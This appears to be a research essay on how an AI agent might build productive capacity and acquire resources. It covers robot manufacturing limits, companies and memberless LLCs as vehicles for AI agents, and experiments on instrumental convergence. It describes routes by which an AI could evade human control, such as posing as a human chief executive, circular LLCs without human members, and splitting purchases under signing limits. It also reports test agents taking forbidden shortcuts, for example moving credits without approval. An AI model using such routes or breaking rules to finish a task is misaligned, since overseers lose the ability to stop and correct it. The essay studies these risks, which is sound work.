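The International Federation of Robotics (2026), in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, put the world's stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, 9% more than in 2024. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 354,000 of them in China, and the federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. Most of these are arms that do one job in one place. Robots that could take over a variety of human jobs are far rarer, and estimates of their number vary.

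Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The federation counted about 7,000 sales that year for industrial and professional use, all of them full-size models over 140 cm tall, according to its announcement in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports two counts of worldwide shipments, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese alliance's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped over 30,000. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1* (2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put the country's shipments above 40,000.

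On any of these counts, production is growing very quickly, and Denain and Rivière put the recent doubling time at six months. But they think the trend is probably anomalous, because production is starting from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The federation's secretary general says in The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* that carmakers are running trials with single- or double-digit numbers of robots per plant. A robot used for marketing doesn't help make more robots, so the six-month doubling time isn't a rate of self-replication.

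Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, shows that a company can start a production line well before it reaches high output. Tesla began making Optimus on a former car line in Fremont, California, in October 2026, and ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) gives chief executive Elon Musk's target as 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That is about a million a year, twice what Denain and Rivière think the world's current reducer output could support. Clearing out the old line took 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, but Musk expects growth to begin with "a shallow slope". Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and whichever is in shortest supply limits output, as Yi (2026) explained in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Tesla has not disclosed how many of the robots it has made.

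### What slows the chain down

Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla describes Optimus as the hardest product it has ever had to scale, because no supply chain for humanoids exists. A reader of Todd's post had made a similar point about car plants, which draw on several tiers of suppliers spread over a whole region and may have to stop the line if any tier runs short. The reader thought that makers still build comparably precise machines by hand, and that getting from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. That is one person's guess, but it points to a gap in input-output tables, which record how much machining a gear needs but not the years a workshop spent learning to do it.

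A shortage of one raw material can stop production, even if that material is normally cheap. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus* (2026) reports that Musk named restricted supplies of Chinese rare-earth magnets among Optimus's unsolved problems. Given several years, manufacturers can redesign the motor or open a new mine. Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would do little to slow growth, but this argument works better for the long run than for the first few doublings, when there may not be time to get around a shortage.

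Energy is a larger share of the economy, and expanding its supply takes a lot of equipment. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and calculates that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Chip factories need cleaner rooms and far finer tolerances than reducer factories. An agent would also need chips both for its robots and to run itself.

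Factories also take time to build. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, where converting a car plant takes 6 to 10 months. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots. Their estimate therefore doesn't contradict Binder's, which covers the later stage when robots build robots.

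Customers and governments can slow this growth further. A factory that runs 99% of the time loses about five hours a month, and IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that many industrial customers expect 99.99%, which allows about three minutes of downtime a month. Humanoids must also meet the safety rules for industrial machines. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids and their parts, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. Binder expects regulation to delay automation but not stop it, because whichever country allowed the robots would soon be much richer. This argument is plausible for a ban in one country, but a delay of a few years can still matter a great deal to an agent with a deadline.

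### How far ahead an agent has to look

In the workshop example, building more capacity is worthwhile only while more than $1/g$ remains before the deadline. If capacity doubles every year, $1/g$ is about 17 months. If it grows at 9% a year, as the stock of industrial robots did in 2025, it doubles every eight years and $1/g$ is about 11.6 years.

Suppose an agent has ten years to produce as much as it can. If its capacity can double every year, it should spend more than eight and a half years building factories, which multiplies its capacity about 380 times, and then use the remaining time to produce the equivalent of 540 years of its original output. If capacity can grow only 9% a year, it should build nothing and start producing on the first day. The agent and its goal are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the growth rate.

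The 9% reflects how many robots firms wanted to buy, so it isn't a physical limit. A single buyer can also grow much faster than that while it is small. An agent with 100 robots can double its stock by ordering 100 more, which is a tiny fraction of the 600,000 installed worldwide each year. An agent that owned all 5 million existing robots could expand only as fast as the industry could. A small agent's growth therefore depends mostly on how quickly it can earn or borrow money, and the industry's slow growth limits it only after it has become very large.

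Buying doesn't remove every delay. If the agent has 18 months left, a new Western factory that takes two years to build is useless to it, even if yearly doubling would otherwise justify building one. The agent would have to convert or rent an existing plant.

### Why an agent might keep people on

Factories still depend overwhelmingly on human labour. The world average is 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, and even South Korea, the leader, has only 1,066, according to a November notice in the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. Binder thinks factory employment might rise while the boom lasted. An agent could hire workers through a company, and at first it would have no other way to get the work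 done.

Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, argues that an agent might prefer to keep human workers. He was responding to a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which the agent knows exactly what each action will do. A real system depends on power stations, chip makers and technicians that it doesn't fully understand, and it may destroy itself if it disrupts them. When Neyer worked on data-centre reliability at Google, he found that getting a robot to reseat optical cables reliably was "really, really hard". A person can do this work on about 90 watts and can heal after an injury.

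The number of parts strengthens his worry about breakdown. Suppose an agent replaces the suppliers of all 10,000 parts in a robot like Optimus, and each replacement has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. The chance that all of them work is only about 37%. The agent would take much less risk by replacing a few suppliers at a time and keeping the old ones in reserve.

But that is also the main weakness of Neyer's argument as reassurance. Richard Ngo replied that it gives an AI a reason not to kill people suddenly, but not a reason to avoid gradually automating their work, which tends to happen anyway as machines get cheaper. Donald Hobson imagined an AI that poses as a human chief executive working remotely and sets up a small robot company. He wrote that its robots could take ten times as long as people to do a job, so long as they were reliable and could make more of themselves. Once the company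 had such robots, the AI would no longer need anyone's help.

How long this takes depends on the last tasks to be automated. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do that one. If production doubled every year, it would reach that limit in a little over four years, provided everyone could learn the task. Until somebody automated it, people could stop the whole economy by refusing to do it. Neyer suggested watching for a sealed data centre that repairs itself and needs nothing from outside except discarded electronics. He thought we were far from building one.

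## How a company could serve as the means

As long as factories need people, an AI agent that wants a factory also needs workers, suppliers and lenders willing to deal with it. They deal with companies every day. An agent that acts through a company can offer them ordinary jobs, orders and loan agreements in the company's name.

### What an agent gains from a company

A computer program can't own the money it earns. The law professor Lynn LoPucki explains in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the law treats a program as property, so a program can't own property or make a binding contract. Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that a program also can't be somebody's agent in the legal sense, because only legal persons can have that role. A company is a legal person, so it can own a building, sign a lease, open a bank account and sue a supplier that doesn't deliver.

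LoPucki illustrates the difference a company makes with a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom. Without a company, the program may be able to collect the ransom in bitcoin, but it can't use the money to lease an office or deal with legitimate businesses. It could pretend to be a human, but that takes fraud, somebody might expose it at any time, and business partners expect to meet a person eventually. A company can send a different employee to every meeting without anyone finding it odd.

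A company can also spend money it hasn't earned, by borrowing against its building or selling shares to investors. If it fails, its creditors can normally take what the company owns but not what the investors own. This protection, called limited liability, makes people more willing to invest because they can't lose more than they put in. It does little else for an agent that owns nothing outside the company.

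Finally, a company can outlast whoever runs it. If a developer retires the AI model that manages a factory, the company still owns the factory, and the owners can put a newer model in charge, though that model might have a different goal. Arbel (2026) proposes a legal form called the A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. The A-corp would own the computing power and other resources the systems need. Arbel expects AI systems that control an A-corp to share control only with systems that have the same goals, so each A-corp would come to act consistently over time.

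With these powers, an agent can repeatedly spend revenue on capacity that earns more revenue. Suppose a company owns \$100,000 of servers that earn \$40,000 a year after electricity, repairs and replacements. If it spends all its earnings on more servers, it doubles its servers in about two years. If it also borrows a dollar at 10% interest for every dollar of its own, it earns 70 cents a year on each of its own dollars instead of 40, and doubling takes about 16 months. But if the customers leave and the servers earn nothing, the company still owes the interest. Even a successful company usually finds that each new server earns less than the last, because the customers who would pay the most already have what they need.

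### A hypothetical medicine company

In a hypothetical case, the founder of a small charity asks an agent to make a cheap medicine widely available. The patent has expired, and each patient needs one course of tablets a year. The founder forms a company, opens its bank account and puts in \$100,000.

That won't pay for much medicine, so the agent first sells software services to small businesses, and after two years these earn \$3 million a year. It then hires a pharmacist and a few people who know how to get a medicine approved, at a cost of \$1 million a year. It doesn't have a factory yet, so it pays a contract manufacturer, a firm that makes products for other companies, \$3.00 per course and sells the medicine to clinics for \$3.20.

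The agent could instead buy a plant for \$40 million. If the plant lasts ten years and the company has to pay 10% a year for the use of the money, this works out at about \$6.5 million a year. Permanent staff and maintenance add \$4 million, so the plant costs \$10.5 million a year before it makes a single tablet. Each course then costs another \$1.00 for ingredients, power and packing. If the company sells $Q$ courses a year, the two options cost the same when

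$$3Q = 10{,}500{,}000 + Q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q = \frac{10{,}500{,}000}{3-1} = 5.25 \text{ million.}$$

| Courses per year | Cost per course from the contract manufacturer | Cost per course from its own plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | \$3.00 | \$11.50 |
| 3 million | \$3.00 | \$4.50 |
| 5.25 million | \$3.00 | \$3.00 |
| 6 million | \$3.00 | \$2.75 |
| 10 million | \$3.00 | \$2.05 |

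When sales reach 6 million courses a year, owning the plant would save \$1.5 million a year. The company now earns about \$3.2 million a year, so it would need more than twelve years to save up the purchase price. Instead, it borrows \$25 million from a bank and sells \$15 million of shares. Selling shares puts the agent's goal at risk, because investors with enough votes could raise the price of the medicine or replace the agent. An agent that wants cheap medicine therefore has a reason to prefer loans and grants, even if they cost somewhat more.

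Once the plant is running, the company can cut its price below \$3.00. More clinics then buy the medicine, which spreads the fixed cost over more courses and allows another price cut. The company adds packing robots later. If they cost \$2 million a year and save 25 cents per course, they pay for themselves only above 8 million courses a year.

Even when average sales justify buying the plant, the agent may save money by waiting. Suppose sales are equally likely to settle at 3 million or 9 million courses a year, and the agent will know which after one more year. At the average of 6 million, buying now is better than never buying, but waiting lets the agent buy the plant only if sales are high and keep the contract manufacturer if they are low. Compared with buying now, waiting costs an extra \$1.5 million on average in the first year and then saves an average of \$2.25 million in every later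 year.

| Step | Did the goal require it? | Who had to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form a company | No, the charity could have acted itself | The founder, the state registry and the bank |
| Sell software services | No, a grant would have done as well | The customers |
| Hire a pharmacist and approval staff | Yes, someone had to do this work | The new employees |
| Get the medicine approved | Yes | The regulator |
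| Pay a contract manufacturer | Somebody had to make the tablets, but not this firm | The manufacturer |
| Buy the plant | No, it made the medicine cheaper | The founder, the seller, the bank, the investors and the safety inspectors |
| Buy robots | No, they cut the cost a little further | The founder and the robot supplier |

An agent that wanted to make umbrellas could have formed the same company and sold the same software, but it wouldn't have hired a pharmacist. The early steps would be the same for most other goals, so an observer learns the least from them about what the agent is trying to do.

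People had to agree at every step, but most agreed only to their own part. The software customers wanted working databases and had no reason to ask what the profits were for. Only the founder could judge the whole plan, and what she had to sign depended on how much authority she gave the agent. According to the legal newsletter The Innovation Attorney, an agent's signature binds a company under Delaware law only if the agent had actual or apparent authority, and actual authority comes from the company's governing documents. The founder might let the agent sign any contract worth up to \$50,000. That limit would cover the software work but not the plant, although 800 contracts of \$50,000 add up to the same \$40 million.

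### Why many firms own so little

If resources are useful for almost any goal, organisations with very different purposes should hold some of the same ones, and they do. A carmaker, a university, a hospital and a church all keep money in the bank, and most of them own buildings. Their specialised equipment has much less in common, as we would expect if money is useful for many purposes and the equipment only for a few. The non-profit organisations are better evidence than the businesses. Most businesses pursue profit, so we can learn little from their similarities about what agents with different final goals would do.

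Many successful firms own hardly any factories. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Its competitor AMD spun off its chip factories in 2009 and still sells processors, relying on factories it doesn't own.

Fixed cost is part of the explanation. If ten companies each built a plant and sold a million courses of the medicine, each course would cost them \$11.50 to make. One manufacturer supplying all ten from a single plant would pay \$2.05 per course, so it could charge \$3.00 and make a good profit. Sharing a chip factory is even more attractive because it costs far more than this plant.

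Fixed costs don't explain who should own the shared plant, though. One of the ten companies could build it and sell the spare output to the others. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase explained why some work takes place inside firms and some between them. A buyer has to find suppliers, compare prices and negotiate a contract, which takes time and money. A firm avoids some of these costs by employing people and telling them what to do. But managers make more mistakes as a firm grows, so Coase expected a firm to expand only until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as buying from someone else.

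Oliver Williamson developed this into a theory of what a firm should make itself, notably in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He paid particular attention to equipment that is worth much more in one business relationship than in any other. For example, the contract manufacturer might need a \$5 million machine that can make only this medicine. Before installing it, the manufacturer can insist on \$3.00 per course. Afterwards, the medicine company could threaten to leave unless the price falls to \$1.50, and the manufacturer might accept, since any price above its running cost of \$1.00 is better than leaving the machine idle. A manufacturer that foresees this will refuse to buy the machine or demand a long contract. The medicine company has a similar worry, because it may have no other supplier if the manufacturer raises its price. No contract can cover everything that might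 happen, so the more specialised the equipment is, the stronger the case for owning it. The company can safely leave ordinary tablet pressing to someone else, because an ordinary press can make hundreds of products.

An AI agent might own more or less than a human firm does. Coase observed that the telephone made it cheaper both to run a large firm and to buy from other firms, so its effect on the size of firms depended on which cost fell more. The same is true of AI. An agent that can compare a thousand offers overnight has less reason to own a factory, but one that can assign a copy of itself to every department may be able to manage a much larger firm than people can. If suppliers might refuse to work with an agent because they are nervous about AI, or because a government could order them to stop, the agent also has a reason to own equipment that a human firm would rent.

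Firms without factories still pay for manufacturing capacity, so they are consistent with the claim that such capacity is useful. But they count against the assumption that an agent with a large goal would end up owning factories and robots. Ownership matters to anyone who wants to be able to stop the agent, because a contract manufacturer can refuse its next order, while a plant the agent's company owns has no separate management that could refuse.

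### How far human firms are a fair comparison

Competition makes the evidence from firms harder to interpret. Firms that run out of cash tend to go bankrupt, so surviving firms would hold cash even if many managers had never understood why it is useful. The fact that surviving firms hold cash therefore supports the claim that cash is useful, but it is weaker evidence that agents work this out and seek cash as a result.

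Firms also face limits that an AI agent might not. Shareholders press managers to pay out spare cash, and may replace managers who hoard it. Competition authorities can block a takeover. Employees have their own values and sometimes refuse an order or report a crime. If these limits keep firms from acquiring more, an agent that escaped them might acquire much more than a firm with the same goal. But some managers expand a business because they enjoy running a large one, even when it does the owners no good. An agent that wanted only cheap medicine would not have that reason to expand, so in this respect we may overestimate how much an AI agent would expand if we judge by human firms.

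The Dutch East India Company shows what a firm may do where nobody can restrain it. The company traded in spices, and the Dutch state allowed it to build forts and keep soldiers. In 1621 its forces conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg, and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants. A commercial aim was enough to cause this once the company had an army and much weaker opponents. But people gave and carried out the orders, so the conquest is weak evidence of what an AI agent would be willing to do. It is better evidence that modern firms show restraint partly because courts and governments are strong enough to enforce it.

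### Companies without human members

The founder of the medicine company can replace the agent or close the company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a company could exist without anyone who holds that power. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he observed that bitcoin lets software receive and spend money without a bank, and suggested that a limited liability company (LLC) with no members (owners) would be a suitable legal form for such software. In his example, software runs a network of vending machines and pays people to install and refill them.

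The argument relies on how flexible an LLC is. Its operating agreement sets out who makes decisions, and according to Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, an agreement can give legal effect to whatever a program decides. LoPucki describes Bayern's method for removing the humans:

1. A person forms two LLCs, A and B, whose operating agreements put the same program in control.
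2. The person makes A a member of B and B a member of A.
3. The person leaves both companies.

Each of the two companies still has one member, which avoids an objection from another lawyer, Matthew Scherer. He has argued that an LLC with no members can exist only briefly under New York law and under the model law that many states follow. LoPucki also doubts Bayern's reading of those laws but thinks the two-company method works. He tried something similar by forming a Delaware corporation that had no board of directors and was managed by an LLC. Delaware accepted the filing, and he concluded that its law doesn't require a human to take part in managing a corporation. The filing is good evidence that a registry would accept such a company, but it doesn't show how a judge would rule if somebody challenged one.

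Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) responds to the objection that courts will find some way to prevent autonomous companies, perhaps because they fear that robots will take over the world. Summarizing his case on an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asked how a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who may act only if they all agree. He added that a company's internal affairs follow the law of the place where it was formed, so if one jurisdiction allows autonomous companies, they can probably operate in others.

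Bayern and LoPucki disagree more sharply about whether this is dangerous. Bayern saw few drawbacks, because a program can already do nearly all of this with the help of one willing human. LoPucki answered that a company without humans would be more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy. A prosecutor can threaten a human owner with prison, and the owner's friends can shame them, but neither works on a program. Copying the company takes little more than copying the program and forming another company, and forming one could cost as little as \$70 in 2018. LoPucki imagined that ten jurisdictions each had a 90% chance of banning such companies. A program with a company in each would keep one on average. If the ten decisions were independent, it would have about a 65% chance of keeping at least one.

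Bayern seems to be right about acquiring resources. The medicine agent got its customers, staff, loan and plant with one cooperative founder, and her departure would have gained it almost nothing. LoPucki's argument is about what happens afterwards. If the agent started to do harm, the founder could remove it if she was still there, and a court would know whom to summon.

Knowing whom to summon depends on company ownership records. LoPucki wrote that most American states didn't ask who owned the companies they registered, and that a bill in Congress to change this had little chance of passing. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

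### The law in 2026

Several American states have passed laws denying that an AI system can be a legal person. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists such laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states that had passed or introduced bills against AI personhood, consciousness or moral status as of June 2026, and criticised the bills as premature. A ban on AI personhood wouldn't affect the medicine company, because the company is the legal person and the agent only runs it. A bill before the Ohio General Assembly would go further and bar AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, but a human manager could still follow the agent's advice on everything.

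Argentina's government sent the Senate a bill that would recognise "automated companies", which Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* describes as companies that do business through algorithms or AI agents and need no employees for ordinary operations. President Javier Milei defended the plan in the Financial Times in June by praising the founding of the Dutch East India Company, which he said gave the world the limited liability company. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original text allowed AI agents to sit on the board, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, said the bloc would seek to require that humans be responsible for these companies. The Senate was still debating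 the bill at the start of October.

Delaware's proposal has attracted the most attention because so many American companies register there. According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an AI agent could be used to raise money or buy companies, but probably couldn't start an LLC because the state's rules include various "human touches". In Fortune in July 2026, she and the head of Norm Ai, a company that encodes laws into AI systems, proposed a new kind of company that an AI agent would manage.

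The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would allow an AI agent to manage a type of company called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. The agent would have to keep a signed record of everything it did. The company would have exactly one member, a human or a Delaware company, which would have to sign the formation papers and provide enough capital. Those papers would state the company's purpose, which could be anything lawful except banking, and the company could not act outside that purpose. A committee that includes the secretary of state and the attorney general would decide which companies could take part in a 30-month trial.

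Several provisions would make Bayern's method harder to use. An AIC couldn't be a member of another AIC, so two AICs couldn't own each other, and an AIC that lost its member would have to close. But an ordinary Delaware LLC could still be the member. If Bayern and LoPucki are right that an LLC needs no humans, a determined founder might try to use an LLC without any as the member. The AIC would also have to name a human representative, and the committee could reject the application.

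Critics have focused on who would pay for harm. If the company had enough capital, the member would normally not be liable for its debts, except in cases such as fraud. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that the law professor David Hoffman called the plan a "solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone. The draft leaves some doubt about whether the member would be protected if, for example, the medicine injured patients and a court awarded them \$50 million, far more than the company had. One section protects the member from the company's debts. Another requires the member to keep adding capital so that the company's assets exceed its liabilities, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, the second section could make the member pay most of the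 award.

According to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), outsiders might find the trial hard to follow because the draft would exempt from public disclosure many of the records companies give regulators. Nobody had introduced the bill by late November, and Fasken expects it to wait until the legislature returns in January 2027 (*AI In The Boardroom E5*, 2026). Until then, an AI agent can still run most of a Delaware company's business if the human owners let it.

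Under the draft, anyone applying to take part would have to swear that they could terminate the AI agent. A member who did so would have to appoint another agent within 30 days and run the company in the meantime. The medicine company's founder could terminate the agent by pressing a button, but she would then need to know how to run a plant that supplies 10 million patients, after years in which the agent had run it for her.

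## What experiments with language models show

The medicine example, in which the agent sells software and buys a plant, is hypothetical. Researchers test what a real language-model agent would do by giving it a task in a simulated workplace and recording what it buys or takes while working on it.

### What a good test needs

Suppose the workplace has a spare computing account that the agent may use but that its instructions don't mention. The agent's task is to prove a theorem in some runs, translate a book in others, and plan deliveries for an umbrella shop in others. If the pursuit claim is right, the agent will often start using the account whatever the task is. To test this, researchers have to change the final goal and keep everything else the same. They also can't tell the agent to get more computing power, because an agent that does so on request is only following instructions.

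The result is much easier to interpret if the experiment is also run with an account too slow to help. If the agent uses the account in 40% of ordinary runs and 2% of runs with the slow account, it probably does so because the account is useful. If the figure is 40% both times, the agent may simply try every tool it finds. If it uses the account in nearly every theorem run but never for the book or the umbrellas, we have learned something about theorems but little about goals in general.

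To find out how far an agent would go, researchers would also have to forbid the agent from taking the account in some runs and see whether it does so anyway. In other runs, they could make the account very large and see whether the agent stops once it has enough.

Many tests of AI agents measure ability rather than inclination. If an agent is told to make money and ends the year with a lot of it, we learn that it can make money, but not whether it would have tried to if its task had been to translate a book. Ability still matters, because an agent that is bad at getting resources won't acquire many even if it tries.

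### Games and written scenarios

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made from 134 choose-your-own-adventure text games. They labelled the scenes for power-seeking and ethical violations, and found some tension between scoring well and behaving ethically. But each story's writer decides which choices exist and which are rewarded, so an agent may seek power in these games because the writer rewarded ambition. The goal and the setting also change together from game to game. Later researchers studied language models' answers to written scenarios, and then agents with working tools.

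*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. None of the categories covers acquiring resources. The model being tested writes an answer to each task, and a second model judges whether the answer shows the behaviour.

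Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to follow the openly available model OLMo-3-7B-Think through its training. The model was trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with a reward whenever an automatic check confirmed its answer, for example to a maths or coding problem. The judge found instrumental behaviour in 25% of the model's answers after the first stage and 38% after the second. The rate rose to 46% early in the reward stage and fell to 12% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 36% after the first stage to 22% at the end.

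So more reinforcement learning didn't steadily increase the behaviour. But Alparslan and colleagues point out that a maths or coding problem gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or protect itself. We therefore can't conclude much from this result about reinforcement learning on tasks where money or computers would help, such as running a company. The exact rates are also uncertain. When a second judge scored the same answers, the two judges agreed 69% of the time on average, and only 55% of the time at the peak, which isn't much better than chance.

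The wording of the tasks is a bigger problem. In one task, the model is in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and is asked to describe "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that lists such steps is partly doing what it was asked to do. In another task, the model is told that its boss cares only about results and may replace it if he thinks the project will fail.

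Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short endings to every InstrumentalEval task. One told the model to put finishing the task first and keep control of the resources it needed, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overruled. The judge found instrumental behaviour in 82% of the answers from one version of the Qwen3 model with the first ending, and in 3% with the second. Someone who saw only the 82% could easily conclude that the model wanted control, when it was following an instruction. Neither figure is a good estimate of what the model would do without such an ending.

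### Agents with a forbidden shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to a good test. Its agents work in a small simulated office with files, policies, logs and tools. Each of the seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut, which is usually against the rules, and the agents are never told to take the shortcut. Two shortcuts involve taking resources. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud credits, and the agent can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In the other, the agent can submit a job to the graphics processors under an account with more privileges than its own. Most of the remaining shortcuts interfere with controls such as a scheduled shutdown.

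Ten models each did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 210 runs per condition. The counts below are calculated from the rates and differences in the paper.

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
| --- | --- |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but somebody is monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but the rule is vague | 14 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
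| Success is critical, with existential framing added | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The agents had permission to take the shortcut in both conditions, so the fall from 17 runs to 1 when it wouldn't help is good evidence that usefulness matters. But even when the shortcut was useful, they took it in only 17 runs (8%), probably because they seldom needed it. They completed 99% of the tasks when the official procedure was open, so a shortcut could hardly improve their chance of success.

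When the procedure was blocked, the agents took the shortcut in 18% of runs. An agent that cared only about finishing would have taken it whenever it could. In some of the other runs, the agents may not have found the shortcut or managed to use it, but in some they clearly declined to. When the cloud team was still 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 transferred the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished.

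Two of Google's Gemini models took shortcuts in about 17% of their runs and accounted for two thirds of all cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Every model faced the same tasks, so the usefulness of shortcuts alone can't explain the difference. Training probably explains much of it, which supports the sceptics' view that training can produce restraint. However, no shortcuts in 168 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%, or 20,000 shortcuts in a million similar tasks.

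In a follow-up, the two Gemini models repeated three of the tasks with the official procedure blocked, and took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report problems instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4, as did an option to file a report that counted as completing the task. The report option resembles the good alternative that makes a bid for power less attractive in Tarsney's model, because the agent can succeed without breaking a rule.

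Mia Hopman and colleagues (2026) also tested for resource acquisition in realistic settings. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Hopman's team found low rates that were very sensitive to text encouraging the agent to act on its own initiative.

*Instrumental Choices* doesn't tell the agents to acquire resources and includes a condition in which the shortcut is useless, as a good test should. But each goal comes with its own office and its own shortcut, so we can't tell whether the agent that moved 500 credits to keep a service running would also have moved them to get an analysis done. The paper says that it doesn't establish convergence across final goals. The shortcuts mostly supply what a task needs at that moment, and such short tasks give an agent little reason to build up capacity for later.

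### Agents told to make money

Companies and universities have also built simulations in which the agent's assigned task is to make money. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the San Francisco AI safety company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email and sets prices, while a formula decides how much customers buy. *Vending-Bench 2* (Andon Labs) lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a software company.

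| Test | Starting money | Length | Score | Best result | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vending-Bench | \$500 | 2,000 messages | Cash and unsold stock | \$2,218 on average (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | \$844 for one person in one five-hour session |
| Vending-Bench 2 | \$500 | One year | Bank balance | \$15,515 on average (GPT-6 Astra) | About \$63,000 for a strong human strategy, by Andon Labs' estimate |
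| CEO-Bench | \$1 million | 500 days | Cash | Three models finished above \$1 million in their best runs | A simple program with fixed rules beat every model |

The \$63,000 figure from Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not a person's actual earnings. The best model earns about a quarter of that, but models have improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in an earlier round, averaged just over \$8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

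Backlund and Petersson gave safety as one reason for the test, writing that acquiring capital is "a necessity in many hypothetical dangerous AI scenarios". The early models were too unreliable for this to be much of a worry. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the vending machine with goods that hadn't arrived, decided that the business had failed, and tried to contact the FBI because it was still paying the \$2 daily fee. Every model failed in some runs, and even the best sometimes sold nothing.

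In its most profitable run, the same model kept adding to its stock. According to the logs, it was ordering new goods when the machine ran low, although it already had more in storage. A test that only counted possessions would have recorded this mistake as a tendency to acquire resources.

Later models still make expensive mistakes. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that had gone out of business and bought cans of soda for \$2.40 each.

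The vending machine is a poor test of whether an agent builds before it produces. In the original version, the machine has twelve slots, and none of the tools described in the paper lets the agent add a second machine. CEO-Bench is a better test because the agent can spend money on research, servers and advertising that may not pay off for weeks. Like the owner of the workshop, a good agent should invest early and then stop investing, because only the cash on the last day counts.

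Most models do this badly, and many go bankrupt. Claude Opus 4.8 gained many customers early but lost them all midway through the simulation, while Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller number to the end. Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so their results may understate what the best agents can now do. The fixed-rule program earned more than any of the models, though nobody would say it was inclined to acquire money, so a high score doesn't show that a model has that inclination.

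### Price agreements between rivals

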